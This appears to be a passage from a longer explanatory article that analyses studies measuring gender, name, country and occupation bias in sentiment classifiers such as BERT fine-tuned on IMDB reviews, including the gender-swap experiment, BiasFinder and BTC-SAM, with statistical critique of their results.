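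## Gender words swapped throughout IMDB reviews

Jentzsch and Turan swapped all the gendered words in every review in IMDB's test half, in what seems to be the most thorough experiment of its kind. Reviewers use gendered words repeatedly, so this is a much bigger edit than filling the one blank in "___ feels sad". A full review also gives a classifier much more information than that short sentence, so swapping only one pronoun among several hundred words may change nothing.

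### Two versions of every review

Each of the 25,000 test reviews has a male version and a female version. Every word on a list of gender words takes its male form in the first and its female form in the second, whichever form the reviewer used. For example, "She leaves her husband" becomes "he leaves his husband" in the male version and "she leaves her wife" in the female version. A positive shift means the male version scored higher.

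The swaps used three lists of word pairs. The shortest has five pairs of pronouns, and the middle one has 17 pairs, mostly words for family members. The longest has 341 pairs, including words such as "cowboy", "priest" and "landlady". The pronoun list doesn't change "husband", so the two versions of the example are "he leaves his husband" and "she leaves her husband". Only the first describes a same-sex couple, so the shift in predicted sentiment could reflect more than the gender of one character.

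Some gendered words have no good counterpart. Jentzsch and Turan replaced "guy" with "gal" and "feminism" with the rare word "masculism". When a word had several counterparts, they used the most likely one or chose at random. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so some male versions probably contain phrases like "I liked his" instead of "I liked him".

The word lists contain no names, so an edited review of a Tom Cruise film may call him "she". Such mismatches are probably more common in the female versions, because reviewers write about men more often. The word counts in the paper's appendix add up to about 99,000 male pronouns and 58,000 female ones. If a classifier gives lower scores to text that reads oddly, the mismatches alone could lower the scores of the female versions. The experiment has no control edit to test for this effect.

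Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned seven pretrained models as classifiers: DistilBERT and the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a BERT variant with far fewer parameters). They trained each model separately on the unedited IMDB training reviews, on the reviews with gender words deleted, and on a set containing a male and a female version of every review, both with the same label. The third version, produced by counterfactual data augmentation, balances the gender words perfectly and doubles the training set to 50,000 reviews.

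Seven models, three conditions and three word lists make 63 classifiers. (A classifier trained on unedited reviews is the same whichever list one tests it with, so the number of separately trained classifiers is 49.)

### Small shifts, more often in favour of men

Of the 63 classifiers, 57 showed a highly significant difference between the two versions. The male versions scored higher on average in 41 of these and the female versions in 16. The table gives the mean absolute shift for the classifiers trained on unedited reviews.

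| Pretrained model | 5 pairs | 17 pairs | 341 pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.0021 | 0.0035 | 0.0047 | 81.2% |
| BERT base | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | 0.0056 | 81.8% |
| BERT large | 0.0031 | 0.0069 | 0.0082 | 80.5% |
| RoBERTa base | 0.0024 | 0.0031 | 0.0036 | 81.8% |
| RoBERTa large | 0.0024 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 82.0% |
| ALBERT base | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0089 | 69.3% |
| ALBERT large | 0.0086 | 0.0155 | 0.0172 | 78.4% |

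Across all 63 classifiers, the average score change ranges from about 0.002 to 0.017. These averages exclude reviews whose score did not change, chiefly those without any word from the list, which make up about 35% of reviews for the pronoun list and 17% for the longest list. With all 25,000 reviews included, the range is 0.0010 to 0.0143.

Longer lists generally produced larger shifts. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that pronouns, family words and other nouns all carry bias. That may be so, but a longer list also changes more words per review, and any change is likely to move the score a little. The longest list has 68 times as many pairs as the pronoun list, but its average shift is only about twice as large, presumably because pronouns are so frequent.

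They also conclude that larger models are more biased, but this holds only within a model family. ALBERT large's predictions shifted far more than DistilBERT's, although it has 17 million parameters and DistilBERT has 66 million. The two RoBERTa models were about equally accurate and differed only slightly in bias.

The paper gives test accuracies of 77 to 84%, but its appendix lists a few lower ones, including 69.3% for ALBERT base. These classifiers are rather weak, since fine-tuned BERT models usually exceed 90% on IMDB. The more accurate classifiers tended to shift less (the correlation between accuracy and mean absolute shift was −0.48), so better-trained versions of the same models might have shown smaller shifts.

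All seven pretrained models date from 2018 or 2019, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The nearest recent test is *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), which prompted models to infer a person's emotions from male and female versions of image captions. For the label "suffering", none of six models, including GPT-5 mini, differed significantly between men and women. *BTC-SAM* (2025) replaces the word list with a language model, which writes short test sentences for sentiment classifiers and rewrites them for another group. That should avoid errors like "I liked his", but the texts are again single sentences.

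### Why almost every difference is significant

A count of 57 out of 63 sounds like overwhelming evidence of bias. Most of it reflects the number of reviews. Jentzsch and Turan used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the shifts by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have the higher total rank. A simpler relative, the sign test, shows how sample size affects the result. It counts only how many reviews score higher in each version. If a share $p$ of $n$ reviews score higher in the male version, the test statistic is

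$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\,(p - 0.5)$$

After correction for 63 tests, a result is significant at the 0.001 level if $z$ reaches about 4.3. This requires a split of 72 to 28 among 100 reviews, but only 51.7% to 48.3% among the roughly 16,300 reviews that contain a pronoun.

RoBERTa base trained on reviews with balanced pronouns, one of the 16 classifiers that favour women, illustrates this. The female version scored higher in 8,682 reviews and the male version in 7,612, with a mean signed shift of −0.0002. (The appendix seems to have swapped the headings of the columns with these counts, since the figures under "greater than zero" barely vary between models and match the number of reviews with no gender words.) The result is highly significant, but the shift is probably too small to matter in any use of sentiment scores.

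Jentzsch and Turan warn that the large sample probably explains the high significance, which need not mean a large effect. The test shows that this particular classifier would probably lean the same way on similar reviews, but it can't show that the same model would do so if retrained. Their paper reports only one classifier for each combination of model and training data.

The direction of the differences is somewhat more informative than their statistical significance. When the classifiers were trained on unedited reviews, the male versions scored higher in 18 of 21 comparisons, more often than random noise would normally produce. But the 21 results are far from independent, because they come from only seven classifiers, each tested with three overlapping word lists. The tendency is also weak within each classifier. In RoBERTa large with the longest list, for instance, about a third of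 the reviews whose scores changed got a higher score in the female version.

### What an average of 0.005 can hide

Even the size of the shift is ambiguous, because very different patterns produce the same average. Take a mean absolute shift of 0.005 over 25,000 reviews. Every review might move by 0.005, or 250 reviews might move by 0.5 while the rest stay where they are:

$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 0.005}{25{,}000} = \frac{250 \times 0.5}{25{,}000} = 0.005$$

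If every review's score moves by 0.005, the label can change only for reviews that were already within 0.005 of the threshold. A dataset without 5- and 6-star ratings may contain very few of these, and a user of the classifier would hardly notice the changes. But a score that moves by 0.5 must reach or cross the threshold. If 1% of the reviews, or 250, move that far, practically all of them get a different label, and the reviewers might reasonably object.

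The published counts rule out the extreme form of the second pattern, because most reviews that contain a gender word changed score at least slightly. But the average could still come mainly from a few hundred large changes. The paper mentions a standard deviation, which would help show whether it does, but leaves it out of the tables. It also doesn't report how many labels changed, which is the central measure in Asyrofi and colleagues' method.

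In very positive or negative reviews, the sigmoid can also hide a large effect of swapping gender words. A drop from 0.99 to 0.985 in the predicted score is a change of about 0.4 in the logit. Jentzsch and Turan don't report logits, so their results give little evidence of how these classifiers would treat mixed reviews.

### Did the classifiers learn it from the reviews?

A fine-tuned classifier could learn to prefer male versions of reviews during either pretraining or fine-tuning. The books and encyclopedia articles used in pretraining may associate women with less favourable language. Reviewers may also give lower ratings to films about women, in which case the classifier could learn during fine-tuning to associate "she" with a negative label. Developers can edit their own reviews but usually have to use the pretrained model as it is, so it matters to them which stage the preference comes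 from.

Jentzsch and Turan attribute the shift to pretraining because editing the gender words in the training reviews had little effect, while switching to another pretrained model had a clear one. Averages calculated from their appendix show a slightly more complicated pattern. Each row of this table covers 21 combinations of model and word list.

| Training reviews | Mean absolute shift | Size of the mean signed shift | Male versions higher | Female versions higher | Not highly significant |
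|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0059 | 0.0031 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Gender words deleted | 0.0050 | 0.0022 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Gender words balanced | 0.0049 | 0.0011 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Balancing the reviews hardly reduced the mean absolute shift, but it cut the mean signed shift by almost two thirds, and the preference for male versions nearly disappeared. ALBERT large accounts for much of the change in the averages. Without it, the mean absolute shift is about 0.0045 in all three rows, and the mean signed shift is 0.0017 with unedited reviews, 0.0020 with deletion and 0.0011 with balancing.

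This doesn't necessarily contradict the pretraining explanation. Balancing trains the classifier on male and female versions of each review with the same label, which could teach it to ignore gender words even if their slant came from pretraining. Deletion is a better test of where the slant came from, because a classifier trained on labelled reviews without the word "she" cannot learn directly from them what "she" predicts. After deletion, the male versions still scored higher in 15 of 21 comparisons, which supports Jentzsch and Turan.

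But deleting gender words leaves the names of actresses, along with everything else that distinguishes films about women. A classifier could learn that such films get worse ratings and apply this to "she", which it learned to associate with women's names in pretraining. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that gender is embedded in reviews much more deeply than a word list can capture.

Their other argument, based on differences between the pretrained models, is weaker. They describe the seven models as trained on similar text, so the text probably doesn't explain those differences. Architecture and training method probably matter more, and these also affect what a model learns during fine-tuning.

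Review text itself seems to contain gender associations. In *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding* (2019), Mishra, Mishra and Rathee trained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, on movie and restaurant reviews, then measured whether male or female words lay closer to positive attributes. Da, Bossa and colleagues report in *Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis* (2024) that the study found men more strongly associated with positive attributes and women with negative ones. Most of the IMDB classifiers showed the same pattern, so the reviews remain a plausible source of it.

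### A classifier that never saw a labelled name

In 2017, Robyn Speer showed that associations from pretraining are enough to produce a demographic shift in predicted sentiment. Speer's tutorial, ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, builds a sentiment classifier from standard parts: GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a huge crawl of the web, and a published list of positive and negative words. A simple classifier learns to tell positive words from negative ones by their vectors and is right about 95% of the time on held-out test words. It scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, with zero as neutral.

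| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 2.04 |
| "Let's go get Chinese food" | 1.41 |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 0.39 |
| "My name is Emily" | 2.23 |
| "My name is Heather" | 1.40 |
| "My name is Yvette" | 0.98 |
| "My name is Shaniqua" | −0.47 |

The gap between Emily and Shaniqua is 2.7 after averaging over four words, so the names' own scores differ by about 10.8. In the same classifier, "easygoing" (8.7) and "imaginary" (−3.0) are about as far apart. The labelled list contains opinion words and not people's names, so the difference must come from the vectors. Speer also tried adding 800 neutral words as a third class, but this changed the results little.

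To measure the problem, Speer scored 153 names typical of four ethnic groups in the United States and calculated an F-value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The F-value was 13.0 for GloVe and 15.6 for word2vec, a set of vectors trained on news. It was 3.8 for vectors from Speer's own project, ConceptNet, which includes a step that removes some known prejudices.

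Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed this kind of test into a general measure. They train a similar classifier on the same word list, calculate how negative it finds each of $t$ identity words, such as nationalities, and rescale the results into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. The measure is how far these shares are from equal:

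$$\mathrm{RNSB} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i \log\left(t\,p_i\right)$$

The measure is zero if every group is equally negative. For nationalities, it was 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet. GloVe is the worst of the three for nationalities, but word2vec is the worst for Speer's names, so it would be unwise to rank vectors on a single test.

These demonstrations show that pretraining can cause the shift, but not that it did so in the IMDB classifiers. Speer's vectors stay fixed, while fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT. The word list also gives Speer's classifier no evidence about people, so nothing can correct the associations in the vectors. Fine-tuning on 25,000 reviews full of names and pronouns might correct such associations or make them worse.

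### Less bias with pretraining than without it

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, found that pretrained classifiers were less biased than those without pretraining, which suggests that pretraining does not simply add bias. They translated the templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German and trained classifiers on Amazon reviews to predict a rating from 1 to 5. Some were fine-tuned BERT models. The baseline was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, trained only on the labelled reviews. It used the words in each review but not their order.

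The baseline had the largest average gaps for both gender and race in every language, including English. Its errors were also more extreme. When the template named a minority, the German baseline often went from "very positive" to "very negative", while BERT was more likely to go from neutral to negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that sentiment datasets are too small to give stable results on their own. This seems plausible. Few Amazon reviewers mention Turks, for example, so a few angry reviews could determine what the baseline learns about the word.

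However, the effect of pretraining depends on the text used. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) compares BERT models pretrained on one language with a version pretrained on many. Developers often fine-tune the multilingual version on English reviews and apply it to languages with few labelled reviews. Classifiers built this way were usually at least as biased as those built for a single language, and sometimes much more biased.

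To find out why, the researchers also fine-tuned the multilingual model on reviews in the target language, which removes the English reviews but keeps the multilingual pretraining. Most of the increase remained, so pretraining was usually responsible. The exceptions were gender in Chinese and race in Spanish, where the English reviews caused the change, so both stages of training could introduce bias.

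In the multilingual study, bias on the templates varied substantially when only the random starting point of the training changed, although accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed stable. A single training run may therefore give a misleading measure of bias, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained each model five times and took a majority vote. Jentzsch and Turan retrained classifiers for 21 of their conditions with different batch sizes (the number of reviews processed at once) and saw no sign of different biases, but they give no figures.

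### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their different comparisons. Jentzsch and Turan tested whether the shift that remains in pretrained classifiers depends on the reviews, and they included no classifier without pretraining. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether pretraining helps or hurts overall. Pretraining could remove the erratic reactions of a classifier trained on too little text and still leave it with a small, widespread bias.

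Their baseline is a support vector machine that ignores word order, so it differs from BERT in more than pretraining, and some of its failures may be due to those other differences. A cleaner comparison would train a pretrained BERT and an identical network with random starting weights on the same reviews.

The experiments also used different texts, full reviews in one and short templates in the other. The race tests often add a word instead of swapping one, for example comparing "that Korean person" with "that person". Jentzsch and Turan measure changes in probability, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measure changes in a whole-number rating. On that scale, most of the small changes in the IMDB experiment would count as no bias.

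Research on other tasks doesn't settle whether bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found in experiments on image classifiers that biases from pretraining tend to survive fine-tuning, even on data that lacks them. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), which includes a test on predicting occupations from online biographies, attributes most of the variation in bias to the fine-tuning data. But editing the associations in that data changed behaviour only occasionally, and only in models without pretraining.

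That last result bears on the IMDB experiment. If such edits can fail to reduce pretrained models' bias even where the fine-tuning data explains most of it, then a failed edit is weak evidence that the data didn't cause the bias. Pretraining is still a likely source of the shift in Jentzsch and Turan's classifiers, given what happened when they deleted the gender words, but the evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that it is the main source.

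### Reducing the shift by training

Developers may be able to reduce the shift without knowing where it came from. In Jentzsch and Turan's experiment, balanced training reviews removed most of the common direction without consistently lowering accuracy. Compared with training on unedited reviews, average accuracy rose for four of the seven pretrained models and fell by about one percentage point or less for the other three. The balanced training sets were twice as large, which may have helped. Replacing the word vectors in Speer's ConceptNet tutorial raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.5%, which Speer takes as proof that there is no trade-off.

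Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, tried to improve on word lists. They paid 524 people to rewrite nearly 100,000 passages so that a person in each had a different gender, race or age, then trained a model to do the same. In one film-review excerpt, an "idealistic kid" becomes an "idealistic old man". Because the model rewrites the whole passage, it can keep pronouns consistent with the person they refer to.

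They then pretrained a version of RoBERTa, called FairBERTa, on the rewritten text and fine-tuned models on rewritten as well as original data. The table shows the results on SST-2. They used the rewriting model to alter the test sentences for the flip rates. The figures in gigabytes are amounts of pretraining text.

| Pretrained model | Flip rate, original training data | Flip rate, rewritten training data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten |
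|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public RoBERTa, 160 GB | 2.55% | 0.41% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 4.08% | 2.55% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 2.55% | 4.08% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| RoBERTa, 3 GB | 2.55% | 1.53% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| FairBERTa, 3 GB | 2.55% | 2.05% | 91.4% | 90.3% |

Fine-tuning on rewritten data lowered the flip rate in four of the five models and raised it in the 16 GB FairBERTa. Accuracy rose or fell by about one point at most. With 16 GB of text, rewriting only the pretraining data or only the fine-tuning data lowered the flip rate from 4.08% to 2.55%, but rewriting both left it at 4.08%.

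Five of the ten flip rates are exactly 2.55%, which suggests that few test sentences contained gender words to swap. The most common rates are consistent with five, eight and three changed labels out of 196. If those counts are right, the puzzling increase reflects a difference of only three sentences. The data are too limited to show which stage of training matters more for film reviews.

Another approach is to repair only the part of the network that responds to gender. Da and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and examined it with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through each component. They feed the classifier a sentence $z$, but give one neuron the value $\tilde{x}_i$ that it would have had if the person's gender were different. If $Y$ is the output, the effect that passes through neuron $i$ is

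$$\left|\,Y(z) - Y(z \text{ with } X_i = \tilde{x}_i)\,\right|$$

They calculated this for 9,216 neurons, 768 in each of BERT's 12 layers. The effect was concentrated in the last four layers for the film-review classifier and in the last three for one trained on Amazon reviews. Fine-tuning may have introduced the effect in these layers, or they may be where the network converts information about a sentence into a sentiment, using associations that earlier layers acquired in pretraining.

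Da and colleagues then froze the other layers and retrained these few on 399 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. They penalised the classifier both for wrong labels and for treating paired sentences differently. The gender difference shrank and accuracy rose slightly, whereas retraining the whole network the same way reduced accuracy. They measured both on the short sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, so the accuracy gain may not carry over to real reviews. Their fairness measure compares the overall spread of scores for male and female sentences, so opposite shifts in different pairs can cancel out, as they do in a signed mean.

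Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, may reduce bias even when developers use it for other reasons. In the multilingual study, distilled models were less biased in most languages and scored only about one point lower on F1, a measure similar to accuracy. However, the distilled versions of the multilingual classifiers often had a larger gender gap than the originals.

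## Test pairs generated automatically from IMDB reviews

Jentzsch and Turan measured how far scores moved but not how many labels changed, and their word lists did not include names. Asyrofi and colleagues built BiasFinder, a program that edits names as well as gender words and counts the changed labels. It automatically turns reviews into templates that keep the reviewer's opinions around the blanks.

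### Testing without a correct answer

Software testers usually run a program and compare its output with a known correct answer. When nobody has that answer, they can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs follow a rule about how they should relate. Someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that $\sin x$ and $\sin(\pi - x)$ are equal. If the program returns different values for the two, it has a bug.

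For sentiment classifiers, the rule is that two versions of a review should get the same label. Let $p(x)$ be the protected features of a text $x$ and $n(x)$ everything else in it. For any two versions $a$ and $b$ with labels $y(a)$ and $y(b)$,

$$n(a) = n(b)\ \text{ and }\ p(a) \neq p(b)\ \Rightarrow\ y(a) = y(b)$$

Nobody has to label the edited reviews, so a program can generate hundreds of thousands of them. But when the classifier labels the two reviews in a pair differently, the tester can't tell which label is wrong, or whether the classifier was biased or merely unsure.

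*Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) had already applied the method to commercial language software and flagged thousands of inputs. Its tool, MT-NLP, changes gender either by replacing a word with its counterpart, such as "actor" with "actress", or by inserting an adjective, so that "soldiers" becomes "male soldiers". BiasFinder also keeps the whole text consistent when a review refers to the same person several times.

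### From one review to sixty

One positive review of the comedy *Never Been Kissed* includes the line "Drew Barrymore is excellent again, she plays her part well". BiasFinder first runs coreference resolution, which groups expressions that refer to the same person, here "Drew Barrymore", "she" and "her". Named entity recognition then identifies "Drew Barrymore" as a person's name. BiasFinder replaces all three expressions with blanks and records each pronoun's grammatical role to prevent errors like "I liked his" when the blanks are filled.

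To test for gender bias, BiasFinder fills the name blank with 30 male and 30 female names, the most common in a list of American names after removing any that both genders use. All the blanks in one version get words of the same gender. The classifier labels each of the 60 resulting versions of the review. BiasFinder then compares every male version with every female version, for a total of 900 pairs, and reports the pairs whose labels differ.

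When a reviewer describes a person without naming them, as in "That guy from 'Blade Runner'", the program analyses the grammar of the phrase to find its main noun, "guy". It then swaps that noun for others from a list of 22.

Coreference software makes mistakes, such as treating one person as two. BiasFinder therefore uses a text only if exactly one group of expressions refers to a person, and every expression in that group is a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase with a gendered noun. This makes the edits more reliable but excludes most film reviews, which usually discuss several people. A dataset of 50,000 reviews yielded only 3,015 gender templates, which may not be typical of the dataset.

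The country test keeps the pronouns and changes only the name. Waabberi stands for Somalia, for example, and Keyghobad for Iran. Each country has one male and one female name, so its result in any given review depends on a single name. (Asyrofi and colleagues describe names from 26 countries, but their count of generated texts works out at exactly 25 per template.)

The occupation test has no one-person limit. It replaces the first occupation in a review, such as "doctor" in a description of Jennifer Jones's role, with each of 79 jobs. It also adjusts "a" and "an" and deletes modifiers, so that a "race car driver" doesn't become a "race car secretary". Occupation isn't a protected attribute in the same sense as gender or national origin, but the verdict on a film should rarely depend on it either.

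### Hundreds of thousands of differing pairs

Asyrofi and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models on half of the IMDB reviews. ELECTRA (a later relative of BERT) and Muppet (a RoBERTa model with additional training on many labelled tasks) are new here. The fine-tuned classifiers are more accurate than those of Jentzsch and Turan. The table shows in how many pairs the two texts got different labels. The fixed templates are the 140 emotional sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, each with 60 ways to fill the blank.

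| Pretrained model | Accuracy | Gender, BiasFinder | Gender, MT-NLP | Gender, fixed templates | Country, BiasFinder | Occupation, BiasFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.1% | 7,723 | 1,447 | 5,674 | 4,794 | 200,400 |
| ALBERT | 89.5% | 14,966 | 993 | 2,678 | 3,566 | 184,496 |
| ELECTRA | 91.2% | 5,862 | 477 | 5,336 | 3,004 | 118,338 |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% | 8,051 | 779 | 4,560 | 2,620 | 134,926 |
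| Muppet | 95.3% | 5,747 | 834 | 4,694 | 2,832 | 85,256 |
| Total | | 42,349 | 4,530 | 22,942 | 16,816 | 723,416 |

BiasFinder found more gender pairs than either rival method for every classifier, which Asyrofi and colleagues present as evidence that it exposes bias better. But which classifier does worst depends on the test. ALBERT has by far the most differing pairs in full reviews and by far the fewest in the fixed templates, so someone who chose a classifier for film reviews based on short sentences could have picked the wrong one.

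The two least accurate classifiers, BERT and ALBERT, have the most differing pairs for country and occupation. This would be expected if some of the differences came from general unreliability, but five classifiers are too few to establish a trend. Asyrofi and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs may reflect ordinary errors instead of bias, and they chose accurate models partly for that reason.

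### Why the totals are not rates

The size of these totals depends heavily on how many versions of each review the program creates. In the country test, suppose that a classifier labels $k$ of a review's 25 versions positive. The number of differing pairs is then

$$k\,(25 - k)$$

If one of the 25 names gets a different label from the rest, a review contributes 24 pairs. If the labels split 12 to 13, it contributes 156. A large total can therefore come from a few reviews, and the number of reviews can't be calculated from the total.

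The 25 versions of each review form $25 \times 24 / 2 = 300$ pairs, so the 2,828 templates give 848,400 possible pairs. BERT's 4,794 differing pairs are 0.57% of these, and the other four classifiers have lower rates. These rates are calculated from the published figures.

This calculation assumes that BiasFinder counted each pair once, not in both orders, which the totals confirm. Because 25 is odd, either $k$ or $25-k$ must be even, so every review contributes an even number of pairs. Counting both orders would double that number and make every total a multiple of 4, but BERT's total of 4,794 is not. The same argument applies to the 79 occupations, where RoBERTa's total of 134,926 is not a multiple of 4. For gender, counting both orders would make every total even, but some are odd.

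The same figures limit how many reviews could be affected. A review with any disagreement contributes between 24 and 156 country pairs, so BERT's total must come from between 31 and 199 reviews, or 1% to 7% of the templates. A rate of 7% would be a real concern for a company that classifies millions of reviews, and 1% much less so, but the paper doesn't report the actual rate.

The next table gives average rates over the five classifiers. The exact number of possible gender pairs is unknown because some templates have no name to replace. However, the 3,015 templates have 153,866 versions in total, which allows at least 1.96 million pairs if each template has as many male as female versions.

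| Test | Templates | Possible pairs | Differing pairs per classifier | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, IMDB | 2,828 | 848,400 | 3,363 | 0.40% |
| Occupation, IMDB | 14,319 | 44.1 million | 144,683 | 0.33% |
| Gender, IMDB | 3,015 | at least 1.96 million | 8,470 | at most 0.43% |
| Gender, fixed templates | 140 | 126,000 | 4,588 | 3.6% |

Occupation has 43 times as many differing pairs as country, mostly because the occupation test has about five times as many templates and ten times as many pairs per template. Its rate of differing pairs is slightly lower, so the larger total is not evidence of greater bias.

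The comparison between tools has the same weakness. MT-NLP makes only about three versions of each text, so it has few pairs to count. Doubling BiasFinder's names per gender from 30 to 60 would roughly quadruple its number of gender pairs without revealing a problem in any new review.

The rate in the fixed templates is at least eight times as high as in the reviews. This fits the earlier calculation with France and Afghanistan, in which a strong opinion of the film made the country unlikely to change the label. The rates for tweets are between those two or close to the rate in the fixed templates. Asyrofi and colleagues also fine-tuned the five models on tweets, with an accuracy of 83 to 86%, and their figures imply average rates of 1.8% for country and 3.1% for occupation. A tweet gives the classifier less text than a film review does, but these classifiers were also less accurate, so length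 may not fully explain the higher rates.

Even a correct rate for the gender test would not measure the effect of gender alone. If the classifier labels $m$ of the 30 male versions and $f$ of the 30 female versions positive, the number of differing pairs is

$$m\,(30 - f) + f\,(30 - m)$$

A perfect split, with every male version positive and every female version negative, gives 900. But a classifier that labels half of each group positive gives 450, although it treats men and women alike. One unusual female name that gets a different label from all the other names gives 30. To separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular name, one would have to check how often two male versions of the same review get different labels. Asyrofi and colleagues don't report this. They also don't report which gender got the positive label more often, so their results can't be compared with the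 slight preference for male versions in Jentzsch and Turan's experiment.

### Whether the edited reviews still make sense

A classifier might change its label because an edit has made the text nonsensical. To check for this, Asyrofi and colleagues asked two native English speakers to rate the fluency of the edited texts without knowing which tool had made them. Each speaker rated 384 texts from each of four sets, on a scale from 1 (absurd or inconsistent) to 3 (natural and consistent throughout).

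| Edited texts | First rater | Second rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasFinder, country | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| BiasFinder, gender | 2.32 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| MT-NLP, gender | 1.78 | 2.28 | 2.03 |
| BiasFinder, occupation | 1.46 | 2.08 | 1.77 |

The perfect score for country isn't surprising, since replacing one first name with another rarely damages a sentence. Occupation scores lowest of the four, and it supplies more than nine tenths of BiasFinder's differing pairs. Its score of 1.77 is below 2, the midpoint of the 1-to-3 scale, though Asyrofi and colleagues consider it passable because they place it above the midpoint. In one of their examples, the "driver of the tour car" becomes the "secretary of the tour car".

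The raters also saw a sample of all edited texts, not a sample of only the pairs with different labels. When fewer than 1% of pairs have different labels, a small number of broken edits could account for many of those pairs while barely changing the average fluency rating.

An earlier version of the paper, which tested only a BERT classifier, comes closer to checking the flagged pairs themselves. Two annotators accepted 76% and 59% of the gender cases as genuine, 65% and 78% of the occupation cases, and 96% and 65% of the country cases. They agreed only moderately. In one case they rejected, the reviewer had blamed the "director" for a dull story, and the edit changed that word to "banker". This removes a criticism of the film-making, so a different label might be correct.

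A fluent text can also lack a clear sentiment. The printed example of gender bias is a review that calls its film "a piece of crap", complains at length that the plot makes no sense, and ends with "My score: 10". Ten stars would put it among IMDB's positive reviews, though most of its wording is negative. The score may be a joke, a mistake or a sign of sincere affection for a bizarre film. The classifier gave different labels to the versions with "Benedetto" and "Elaisha". The name may have changed the label because the rest of the review was so contradictory, in which case replacing "movie" with "film" might have changed it too. BiasFinder has no control edits to test this.

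Neither of the two names looks like one of the 30 most common American names for its gender, although the method is supposed to use only those. They also differ in more than gender, since Benedetto is recognisably Italian.

All five classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, and no one seems to have run BiasFinder on newer fine-tuned IMDB classifiers. Research has moved towards prompted models. *HInter* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to them, partly with IMDB reviews. Abdel (2025) proposes GenFair, a tool that varies the starting texts more systematically because templates tend to be too uniform.

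### Correcting a label by majority vote

Asyrofi and colleagues also suggest using the generated versions to correct predictions. For each new review, the system could create versions of it, classify them all and return the most common label. If a single unusual name had caused a wrong label, the labels from versions with other names would outnumber it.

Voting requires about 60 predictions for each review and works only for reviews that BiasFinder can turn into templates. It also fails in the clearest case of gender bias, where all 30 male versions are classified as positive and all 30 female versions as negative, because the vote is tied. Averaging the scores would produce the same result for both genders, but it would not show which label was right.

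### Test sentences written by language models

BiasFinder can test only what reviewers have written about, and few of them mention religion or disability. *BTC-SAM* uses a language model to generate the test sentences, so a tester needs to supply only the type of bias and the groups. It used ChatGPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for this.

The language model first lists stereotypes, such as "engineer" for "he" and "nurturer" for "she". It then writes sentences based on these stereotypes and rewrites each sentence for the other groups. For example, a sentence about an Asian engineer who wins an award for robotics research becomes one about a Black engineer. Further prompts produce paraphrases with different words or sentence structures, and new sentences on other topics. Because 78 to 93% of the first sentences were positive, the prompt for new wordings also asks for versions with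 the opposite sentiment.

With ChatGPT-3.5, this method produced 5,898 test cases containing 23,562 sentences. The sentences average about 22 words, compared with about 7 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The researchers ran the test cases on 14 publicly available classifiers and counted a case as failed if any two of its versions got different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart.

None of the 14 appears to be an IMDB classifier, but two were trained on the film-review excerpts in SST-2. One is the DistilBERT model from the France and Afghanistan example, and the other is based on GPT-2. The table gives the share of failed test cases.

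| Type of bias | Groups | Average of 14 classifiers | DistilBERT, SST-2 | GPT-2, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 11.0% | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Religion | 4 | 17.0% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

(The published results for gender are contradictory. The figures for individual classifiers average 11.2%, whereas the summary gives 5.8% for gender and 11.2% for race, so the rows may be mislabelled.)

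The film-review classifiers did better than average throughout, but they aren't necessarily fairer. Some of the others choose among many emotions, so they have more ways to label matched sentences differently. In one of the printed failures, two sentences that differ only in whether a pair at a concert is teenage or middle-aged get different labels, "joy" and "admiration". A classifier with only two labels would probably call both positive. DistilBERT's 3.0% for nationality also shows how much the sentence matters, since a country's name affected the same model's prediction so strongly in a sentence without any opinion.

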